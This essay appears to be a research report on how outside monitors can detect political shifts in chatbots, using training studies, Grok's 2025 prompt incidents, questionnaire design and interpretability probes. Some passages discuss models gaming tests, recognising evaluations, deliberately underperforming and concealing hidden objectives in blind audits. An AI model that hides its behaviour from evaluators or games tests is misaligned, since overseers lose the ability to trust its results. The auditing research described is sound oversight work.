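In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

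Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers compared two popular sets of examples: WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains computer-generated tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly affected the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The examples had similar leanings, with 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. Researchers normally use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, with no political aim.

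The next stage, preference training, shows the model pairs of answers and rewards it for favouring the better one. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage barely changes a model's values with standard datasets, because the two answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in style. Yet in their own figures, one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points and another by 20, and a monitor would count either as a large shift. When the researchers built pairs that differed in stance, one method raised support for immigration by 53 points and another had no effect, so the size of the shift also depends on the training method.

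Faulborn and colleagues found a leftward lean in models trained to follow instructions from all three open families they tested (Falcon, Llama and Mistral). The base versions scored near zero, which could mean that they were centrist or that their answers were erratic and cancelled out, since base models are not built to answer questions. One base Llama model looked moderately left-wing when asked to give its "opinion" of a statement and far to the right when asked to "respond" to it. Some of the apparent move to the left after training may therefore be a move from no consistent position to a mildly left-wing one.

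These studies make it plausible that routine training shifts a closed model's politics too. Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and others that found supervised fine-tuning to be the main source of Gemini's safety behaviour, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to small open models. The size and direction of the effect are much less likely to carry over. The models in *Value Drifts* have at most eight billion parameters and went through two stages of training on public data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train far larger models on data that outsiders can't examine. If a new GPT model moves left, the open-model results show only that a new set of example answers could have caused the shift.

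### Grok in 2025

The cause of a shift is easier to work out for Grok, because outsiders could sometimes read the instructions behind its answers. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X, Musk's social network, with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it.

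On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had altered the prompt without authorisation early that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the person. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts.

Grok's published prompt made the events of July easier to follow, though still not easy. Early that month, xAI added a line instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the line the same day. Press reports linked the line to the posts. Four days later, xAI gave another explanation, saying that a software update had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.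 xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions. The published line fitted the date and the behaviour, but by xAI's account, outsiders were missing an important part of the cause.

In September 2025 The New York Times compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time. By 11 July, more than half had moved to the right and about a third to the left. The newspaper presented the changes as Musk remaking Grok to suit his views, and he had publicly complained about particular answers and promised to fix them.

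xAI documented that the instructions changed and roughly when. The claim that a given line moved a given answer is an inference, but one that anybody can test. They can put the old and new prompts in front of the same model through the API and ask the same questions. It is essential to hold the model fixed, because xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and a comparison across that week could otherwise confuse new instructions with new weights. The claim that the changes were meant to bring Grok into line with Musk's opinions is a further inference, about people, and no test of the chatbot can settle it.

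Outsiders have no such trail to follow for Grok 4.3's answers on abortion or Claude Opus 5's more neutral days in September 2026.

### Why answers don't reveal intent

If three companies' chatbots each shifted from left-leaning to neutral on 20 of every 100 answers to contested questions, a monitor would record the same result for all three, even if the causes differed. One company might have wanted to please politicians who had called its chatbot biased. Another might have trained its model to be more careful with all sensitive subjects, including medicine and law. The third might have added a large batch of ordinary conversations to its training data, hoping to make its assistant more helpful, and got something like WildChat's effect on immigration.

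Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why more answers may not help:

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{side effect} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{side effect})} \times \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{side effect})}$$

If a deliberate change and a side effect are equally likely to produce the answers, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the monitor's beliefs about the cause stay the same, however many questions they ask.

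Some patterns favour one explanation over others. If a chatbot also became more careful with medical and legal questions on the same day, that would suggest general safety training. A change confined to questions about the company's owner, like the February instruction about Musk and Trump, would be hard to explain as an accident. But these clues can mislead. A deliberate change may spill over into other subjects, since training on one topic usually affects others too. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code, for example, its continuations of Wikipedia articles also changed. A company could also make a political adjustment broad on purpose to hide it.

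Even when an instruction is clearly deliberate, it can be unclear whether the company or one employee intended it. Someone at xAI deliberately wrote the May instruction. The company says that person violated its policies, but outsiders can't check this from Grok's replies.

Evidence from outside the chatbot, such as release notes and published prompts, helps to establish what changed and when. Companies sometimes answer direct questions, as Parasail did. But when Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. A company's explanation deserves some caution when the company has an interest in blaming a bug or a single employee.

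Ristea and Mavroudis discuss attestation, a technical form of disclosure. The provider would run the model on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact weights and settings used to produce it. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that a configuration had changed. But commercial AI services lack much of the necessary infrastructure, and the auditor couldn't learn from the proof why the company made the change.

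Showing that a company intended a shift requires evidence about the people who made the decision. The most useful records are those written before the shift, such as instructions to the people who rate answers, the goals set for a training run, or messages about which answers an executive disliked. These records may become public through a court case, a legislative inquiry, a government contract or a former employee. Witnesses can explain what documents leave out, such as whether anyone approved a change, but they may know only part of the story or have a grievance.

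A monitor with saved answers can check some of these accounts. If a former employee shares an instruction that supposedly moved a chatbot to the right, the monitor can add it to the dated version in use at the time and repeat the questions. The account becomes more credible if the instruction reproduces the shift, but if the answers move only a third as far, something else probably contributed too.

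## What a fixed set of questions misses

A monitor's saved answers cover only the questions it asked. A chatbot's score on a repeated questionnaire can stay the same while its political answers change on other questions or in other kinds of conversation.

### Changes too narrow to find

Suppose an update changes a chatbot's answers to a share *p* of all the political questions that people might ask. If a monitor has picked *n* of those questions at random, the chance that the set includes at least one changed answer is

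$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an update affects 0.5% of political questions, a set of 200 randomly chosen questions has a 63% chance of including at least one affected question. If the update affects 0.1%, the chance is 18%. For a 95% chance, the monitor would need 598 questions in the first case and 2,995 in the second.

Question sets that people write themselves can miss even more, because writers tend to choose familiar disputes such as tax and abortion. For example, Grok's February 2025 instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump probably would not have changed its answer to any proposition in the Political Compass Test. Drawing political requests at random from collections of real conversations would bring the set closer to what people ask.

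Even if the set includes a question whose answer changed, the average may hardly move. With 200 questions asked five times each, the answers to about eight questions would have to reverse completely, all in the same direction, to reach the smallest detectable shift of 0.075.

Looking at each question separately avoids this dilution but requires more repeats. With the same run-to-run spread as before (0.6) and a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, five runs can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 1.7 points, close to a full reversal. Twenty runs lower that threshold to about 0.85 points. For averages, by contrast, extra questions help more than extra repeats.

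A cheaper approach is to ask several thousand questions once each and then repeat only those whose answers appear to have reversed. At the GPT-6 Astra price used earlier, one pass through 2,995 questions would cost about $75. The monitor needs the old version's answers to the same questions, so it has to run the first pass before anyone suspects a change.

### Opposite shifts that cancel out

An average can also hide large differences between topics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. For the voter comparison, they told each model to pretend to be a US voter and gave it 46 policy questions from a large election survey.

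They conclude that the models seem moderate because their strongly partisan positions in opposite directions average out. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Their detailed results are more liberal than that conclusion suggests. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. In the comparison with voters, every model was on the Democratic side overall.

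The study also measures how mixed each model's views are, by scoring conservative answers +1 and liberal ones −1 and calculating the variance. The models averaged 0.60, about the same as strongly partisan voters (0.61), while the median voter scored 0.79. When every answer is +1 or −1, however, the variance depends only on the average answer *m*:

$$\text{Variance} = 1 - m^2$$

A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of a model's answers fall on one side and 18% on the other, but it can't show which topics are on which side. If a new release moved three policing answers from right to left and three immigration answers from left to right, neither the average nor the variance would change.

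A monitor can detect such a swap by averaging the sizes of the topic shifts, ignoring their direction. Suppose a set has eight topics with 25 questions per topic, each asked five times, and that one topic moves 0.4 to the left and another 0.4 to the right. The ordinary average doesn't change, but the average size of the shifts should be about 0.15. Even an unchanged model would score about 0.06, because random differences no longer cancel out, so the monitor has to compare the result with a null test.

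A chatbot's overall lean is an equally poor guide to its answers on one topic. In The Washington Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*.

### Changes that appear only under some conditions

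Many chatbots decline to say whom a user should vote for. *LLMs as voting advice machines* gave models descriptions of voters and asked for a recommendation. Refusal rates ranged from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and newer versions tended to refuse more often than older ones. A monitor who relies on direct questions may therefore learn less about a chatbot's political leaning with each release.

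Such refusals can conceal choices that a company's models make when asked through the API. Convovo, a commercial research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, examined nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor in the 2026 midterms. Its question told the chatbots not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to recommend a candidate, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 usually named one when asked the same question through the API.

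Convovo published its data and code. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, used them to work out what lay behind the headline percentages. Convovo had asked each model about 479 races three times on 21 October, with web search on:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other, such as an independent | 13 | 24 |
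| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures of 97% for Democrats and 92% for Republicans count only the answers that named a major-party candidate. As shares of all answers, they fall to 75% and 66%. The models still differ greatly, and they chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

OpenAI objected that the API test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection is fair, because a voter who asked the app directly would have got a refusal. But Parikh said that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards, and that the apps then gave largely the same recommendations. He also expects the lean to appear in more general conversations, such as those about which issues matter most. If so, a monitor who asked the apps only for a recommendation could record a refusal every week and miss any change in the apps' answers to indirect questions.

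The models also searched for different topics. GPT looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion more often, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Where search terms are visible, a monitor can track them as a separate measure. A change in what a chatbot looks up could alter its advice even if its answers to a questionnaire stayed the same when search was off.

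Convovo then turned search off and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. In a sample of 30 races, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times, while Grok chose three Democrats and refused 27 times. In the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights" and that Grok's came from its searches.

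The evidence is stronger for GPT than for Grok. The new test changed both the search setting and the information about the candidates, so either could have caused Grok's refusals. Grok also refused 92% of the time, which leaves few answers from which to judge its lean. 林 reports that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra input tokens that Convovo could neither read nor remove, and these may have included instructions that affected the choice. Listing the names with search on would at least separate the effects of Convovo's two changes.

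The study covers one date, so it can't show that either model's answers had shifted. Repeating it will also require new questions, because the election is over.

Other changes may appear only with particular users or in particular languages. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton CITP, 2026) describes an audit in which memory changed the answers given to Democrats most on voting advice and those given to Republicans most on local news. Testing only one of those subjects could have missed one party's largest shift. In the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, the economic score moved right in English and slightly left in Spanish.

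A questionnaire that opens a new chat for every question also misses what happens in long conversations. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to the "Make America Great Again" movement, and later said he is on the left on immigration. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but compared the candidates on the issues he raised, so any slant would be in what it included.

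Vetto, a commercial evaluator, tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model playing the user. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the outside rerun of Anthropic's paired-request test, Gemini did far better than Grok. The tests define neutrality differently, so conversation length may not explain the reversal, but a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

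Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes expensive. Three languages, three kinds of user, two conversation lengths and two styles of question make 36 combinations. Asking 200 questions five times in each would take 36,000 answers and cost about $900 a round at the price used above, compared with $25 for one combination. Long conversations would add to that cost. A monitor could instead run one standard combination every week, along with two of the other 35 in rotation. Covering all 35 would take more than four months, so a change confined to one of them could go unnoticed for that long.

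### Questionnaires that become targets

A developer who knows the questions can train a model to give balanced answers to them without changing how it handles other political requests. This could also happen by accident, because developers train models on web text, and the propositions of the Political Compass Test are on the web, along with discussions of how chatbots answer them.

In a related example from safety research, Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had begun to misbehave more widely. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made its answers on chat tests look good, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. Training that resembled the test had improved the test result much more than the behaviour the test was meant to represent.

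Nothing comparable is known about political questionnaires. xAI's change to Grok's system prompt after a low SpeechMap score comes closest, but it may have reduced refusals on all contentious requests, not just those in SpeechMap.

A model may also answer differently because a prompt looks like a test. Kaplan's review of the research finds that models can often recognise tests and that larger models are better at it. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. But Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being tested. In Kaplan's own experiment, the questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the others, though Kaplan can't rule out an effect.

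None of this research is about political stance, so nobody yet knows whether chatbots give more balanced answers when they recognise a political questionnaire. But a survey item with four fixed options is easier to recognise than a request for help with a ballot.

One way to look for either problem is to write an unpublished counterpart for each public question, on the same issue and with the same political direction. If a new release moves towards the centre on the public questions but not on their counterparts, it may have been trained on the public ones. With 200 questions of each kind, five runs each, and the spreads used earlier, the smallest detectable gap between the two shifts is about 0.15, or less if paired questions shift similarly enough to reduce the noise.

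To check for test recognition, a monitor can put the same issues to a model in survey wording and as everyday requests. Röttger and colleagues found that the two formats often give different answers anyway, so a difference in one round is weak evidence of recognition. If the difference grows from one release to the next, the model may have begun to recognise the survey, or it may have become more cautious with survey questions in general, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Neither comparison would reveal a shift hidden by reasoning, like the one in Kaplan's experiment.

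Everyday requests are worth including in any case. In a Pew survey cited by IBTimes UK, 76% of Americans who had used chatbots for election information had looked for candidates' policy positions, and 40% had wanted help choosing. Voters told NPR that they used chatbots to research minor races, make tables comparing candidates and check viral claims. However, such requests are harder to score and soon become outdated.

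### Secret questions and how others can check them

A monitor can combine a public set of questions, which stays the same for years, with secret questions that change regularly. Anyone can repeat the public test and compare the results with old ones. The secret questions show whether the model behaves the same way on material its developer hasn't seen.

Replacing questions can itself create an apparent shift. If the same model averages −0.20 on one secret set and −0.35 on its replacement, it will seem to have moved 0.15 to the left. A monitor can avoid this by replacing only some questions at a time and measuring each shift on the questions that both rounds share. For example, a monitor that has 100 secret questions and replaces 20 every quarter would measure each quarterly shift on the 80 that stayed.

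After five quarters, none of the original questions is left, so the monitor has to add up five quarterly shifts to compare the latest round with the first. Each shift has a standard error of about 0.06, and if those errors are independent, the standard error of the total is about 0.14. It would have been 0.055 if the monitor had asked the same 100 questions in both rounds. The monitor can check the total against the public core, but if the two disagree, it still has to work out whether the developer trained on the core or the quarterly errors added up.

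Secret questions also don't stay secret from the company being tested, because every question goes to its servers. A monitor who tests dated versions can reduce this problem by writing new questions for each comparison, putting them to the old and new versions on the same day, and then retiring them, so the company has no chance to train the new version on them first. This works only while the old version is available, so it can't be used for changes in an app, where the new system immediately replaces the old one.

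Keeping the questions secret makes the result harder to check. Other people can't repeat the test or see whether the questions are loaded, whether the topics are balanced, or whether the monitor dropped questions that produced unwelcome answers. 林 could recalculate Convovo's percentages because the questions and every answer were public. If Convovo had released only the 97% and 92%, readers would not have known that more than a fifth of each model's answers were refusals.

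Keeping questions secret also conflicts with item-level reporting, which normally means publishing each question beside its change in score. The monitor can report results for secret questions by topic at first, then publish each question's full text and answers when it retires the question.

The monitor can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions before the first round, so that others can later check that nobody altered them. The hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would change it. A hash can't show that the questions were fair, and a dishonest monitor could prepare ten sets, publish a hash for each and later reveal only the set with the most striking result. A public register that states in advance which set the monitor will use, and when, would make that much harder.

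An independent reviewer can also read the questions and rerun a sample in confidence, though this adds one more person who might leak them. Alternatively, two groups with different politics could write separate secret sets to the same published specification. This costs about twice as much, but if both groups find a similar shift, biased question writing becomes a less likely explanation.

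## Reading the model's internals: what it adds and what it needs

Someone who has a model's weights can look for political changes without relying only on questions. They can run the model themselves and record its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing each text. Researchers have found patterns in the activations, called directions, that correspond to political viewpoints, and they can measure how far along a direction a model's activations lie.

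### How researchers find a political direction

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three small open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna). As labels, they used the DW-NOMINATE scores of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 US Congress, including the president. Political scientists use DW-NOMINATE to score US politicians from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) based on their voting records.

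They then asked each model for a statement by each politician and recorded the activations. The prompts differed only in the name. The recordings came from the attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Llama 2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. For each head, the researchers fitted a linear formula, known as a probe, to predict the politician's score:

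$$\hat{y} = \boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{x} = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_d x_d$$

Here **x** is the list of numbers from one head, and **θ** is a list of coefficients chosen to bring the predictions close to the real scores. A penalty on large coefficients makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The fitted **θ** is the direction, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted conservatism.

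Kim and colleagues fitted each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. With more than a thousand heads, some might fit any set of labels, so the researchers also shuffled the scores among the politicians, and the correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear formulas did no better overall, which supports the idea that a linear formula captures most of the information in the activations.

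The models might still have memorised facts about famous politicians. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which uses politically balanced panels. The probes had evidently picked up more than a list of politicians, although the models' training data probably also included a lot about the slant of Fox News and CNN.

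Other researchers start from labelled texts instead of names. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative samples. For each head in a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, they averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{conservative}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{liberal}}}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{conservative}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{liberal}} \rVert}$$

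The choice of method can greatly affect the results. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the same Llama model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random, a fitted direction placed the Republican one further right 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a simple difference of averages. When Tam asked the model to name the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. The 64.4% is not directly comparable with the other figures, partly because many tweets contain nothing partisan, but Tam concludes that the activations hold more partisan information than the model's answers reveal.

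### Testing a direction by steering

A direction may predict a politician's score and yet have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it generates text:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\sigma\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

Here σ reflects how much the activations normally vary, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 statements on nine issues, with α between −30 and +30. GPT-4o rated them on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. Higher values of α produced more conservative text in all three models, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two. Stronger pushes made the text incoherent.

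Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and much less well on free speech and trust in science. A direction that barely affects the answers on a topic is a poor basis for claims about the model's stance on that topic.

Gurgurov and colleagues steered a quarter of Llama 3.1's attention heads and gave the model the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in 11 phrasings. In English, the scores moved the intended way with every phrasing. Directions fitted on English text also moved the scores in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but sometimes made many of the answers unusable. At the strength used for the main English result, steering left raised the number of unusable Turkish answers from less than one to about 33, and steering right raised the Romanian number from about three to 26. The English number stayed below two. The English result is therefore good evidence that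 the direction influences the answers, but a Turkish score based on about half of the propositions is much weaker evidence.

The heads that best predict politics are not always the ones that influence it most. In Gurgurov and colleagues' model, the most accurate head was in layer 30 of 32. But Kim and colleagues found that steering the later layers of their older models had almost no effect. Tam steered at layer 18 because a change made in the last layer would have no later layers to carry it into the text.

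### Comparing two versions from the inside

To compare an old version with a new one, a researcher can give both the same *n* texts and measure the average movement along a fixed direction **v**:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v} \cdot \left(\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x_i) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer. If **v** points from liberal to conservative, a positive Δ means the new version's activations look more like those that accompany conservative text. The comparison works best when the company made the new version by training the old one further, because the new version keeps most of the old one's internal arrangement.

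If the company trained the new model from scratch, the old direction is no longer a valid measure. Training starts from random numbers, and nothing ties a particular concept to a particular place in the list. In a simplified network, one could rotate all the activations by **R**, rotate the coefficients **u** that read them in the same way, and get exactly the same output:

$$(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{u}) \cdot (\mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

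Two models can therefore give identical answers with different activations. For example, one model's activations might be just two numbers, the first for political slant and the second for formality. If another model has them in the opposite order, a researcher who applies the first model's political direction to it will mistake formal writing for conservative writing. If the two models' activations have different lengths, the researcher can't apply the direction at all.

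Even within one model, *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found that political directions fitted in different languages stayed disconnected until the researchers rotated each language's activations to match English. Separately trained models need such a step even more. A researcher can run both models on the same texts and look for the rotation that best matches their activations.

Another option is to fit a new direction in each model and use common reference points. Let *L* and *C* be the average readings when a model writes as known liberal and conservative politicians, and *p* the reading for its ordinary answers. Its relative position is

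$$\text{position} = \frac{p - L}{C - L}$$

Suppose the old model has *L* = 2, *C* = 10 and *p* = 5, and the new one has *L* = 20, *C* = 60 and *p* = 38. The raw readings can't be compared, but on a scale from liberal (0%) to conservative (100%), the position moves from 37.5% to 45%. The position can also change because a reference point moves. If the new model imitated conservatives more mildly, so that *C* was 50, its position would be 60% even though its ordinary answers were the same.

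Both approaches measure only the direction that the researcher chose. A crosscoder, by contrast, is a network that learns from two models' activations on the same texts and describes both with one list of features. Each feature has a direction in each model:

$$\mathbf{h}_A \approx \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{a}_i \qquad \mathbf{h}_B \approx \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{b}_i$$

The number *f*ᵢ measures how strongly feature *i* is present in a text. If **b**ᵢ is close to zero, only model A uses that feature. Such a feature could reveal a political difference that nobody had thought to ask about.

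*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applied the method to models with different designs. It reports one feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and another for American exceptionalism. To check that the first was not a general propaganda feature, the researchers steered it on prompts about controversies in other countries. The output turned to the "Communist Party" every time. The American exceptionalism feature passed a similar check. These tests support the labels, but they don't show how often either feature shapes an ordinary answer. Measuring that still requires asking both models about China and the United States.

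### When internal readings and answers disagree

Kaplan directly compared internal readings with answers, using the same models whose training on harmful medical advice helped calibrate the measurement method. Kaplan took the readings with published code by Nghiem and colleagues, which finds a direction for each of seven traits, and averaged them over 115 prompts at one intermediate layer of each model. Power-seeking was the trait closest to the self-interest questions.

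| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B: internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: change in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B: change in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
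| Llama 3.1 8B: change in aligned answers (points) | Not trained | Not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

In Llama, which has no reasoning phase, the internal reading and the self-interest answers shifted together, though not in exact proportion. At a harmful share of 75%, the internal reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while the answers had reached 61% of theirs.

With Qwen's reasoning on, its answers barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%, while the internal reading rose steadily. With reasoning off, the answers changed along with the internal reading, and at a harmful share of 75% both had reached 71% of their full shift. A tester who used only the reasoning mode would have passed a model whose weights had changed substantially.

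A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. At 75%, aligned answers dropped by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drop, but that result is less certain. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a harmful position and then disguising it, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Reasoning may hide the change because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly.

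Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything. The readings therefore measure what training did to the model and do not predict what a user will see after it has reasoned. An outsider who can switch reasoning off can recover much of the same information from the answers, so anyone tracking political answers could run part of the question set without reasoning in every round. However, the experiment concerned safety traits in two small models, and whether its results extend to political stance is untested.

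The readings also shifted with changes unrelated to harm. Training Qwen on correct medical advice did not make its answers less aligned, but it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful content. Someone who compared only the original model with the fully harmful version would have attributed the whole shift to harmful advice, although about two thirds came from ordinary training. Kaplan used a baseline model to separate the two effects, but an outside evaluator who receives only the old and new releases has no such baseline.

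Chance in training adds more uncertainty. Two training runs on the same data with different random starting points gave readings that, on some traits, differed by up to about a fifth of the full shift. This variation matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a new batch of training data caused the difference between two releases, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the releases differ.

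Internal readings may not give an earlier warning either. According to Kaplan, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably misaligned.

### Stance, topic or style?

A political direction may reflect the subject or tone of a text instead of the model's stance. When Kim and colleagues had Mistral write an essay presenting both sides of immigration, the reading was liberal during the case for immigration and conservative during the case against it. If a later release described the conservative case at greater length, its average reading would move right, even though it still presented both sides.

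The same difficulty appeared when Tam steered Llama on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. Steering reversed the stance of some completions. Medicare for All became "more equitable and effective" with a push to the left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" with a push to the right. But for "Repealing Obamacare would", both pushes produced text against repeal. The left-steered version quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid, and the right-steered one cited medical associations. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the left-steered text had Barack Obama calling the idea a "grave threat". Tam could not trace such quotations to anything the people had said. Steering affected who appeared in the text and how it sounded, but only sometimes which side it took.

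This is unsurprising for a direction fitted on tweets, because Republicans and Democrats in Congress tweet about different subjects in different styles. One way to separate stance from subject and style is to test the direction on texts that mix them, such as a left-wing argument about border security written in the style of a Republican press release. If the reading follows the style, it does not measure stance.

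Removing the direction did not make the model neutral either. The sentence about Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the output still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, reappear in later layers or be spread across the weights. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar idea and learns separate directions for different dimensions of political opinion. An unchanged reading on a single direction is therefore weak evidence that a model's politics are unchanged.

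Kim and colleagues warn that their US scale may not suit less polarised countries. Nourji (2026), who extended the approach to the European Parliament, called it an open question whether models represent politics outside the United States in a comparable way.

For these reasons, an internal reading needs confirmation from the model's answers. If the reading changes between versions but the answers don't, whether reasoning is on or off, the researcher has found an internal difference with no known effect on what the model tells people about politics.

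### Blind audits with different levels of access

The studies so far looked for a trait that the researchers already had in mind. In a blind audit, investigators receive a model with a hidden behaviour and have to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that established this approach, in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which of the two mattered more. In another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

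Both results favour inside access, but they cover few models. Human teams are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. Several of its authors work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours are close to political tuning. One is scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the other is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to admit to the behaviour. They made one model for each combination of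 behaviour and methods, 56 in all.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best additions all worked from outside:

- *Text completion* has the model continue raw text without the usual chat format (58.0%).
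- *User sampling* has the model write what a user might say next (53.2%).
- *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer (51.6%).

In each case, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the technique. Without those prompts, the techniques did no better than conversation.

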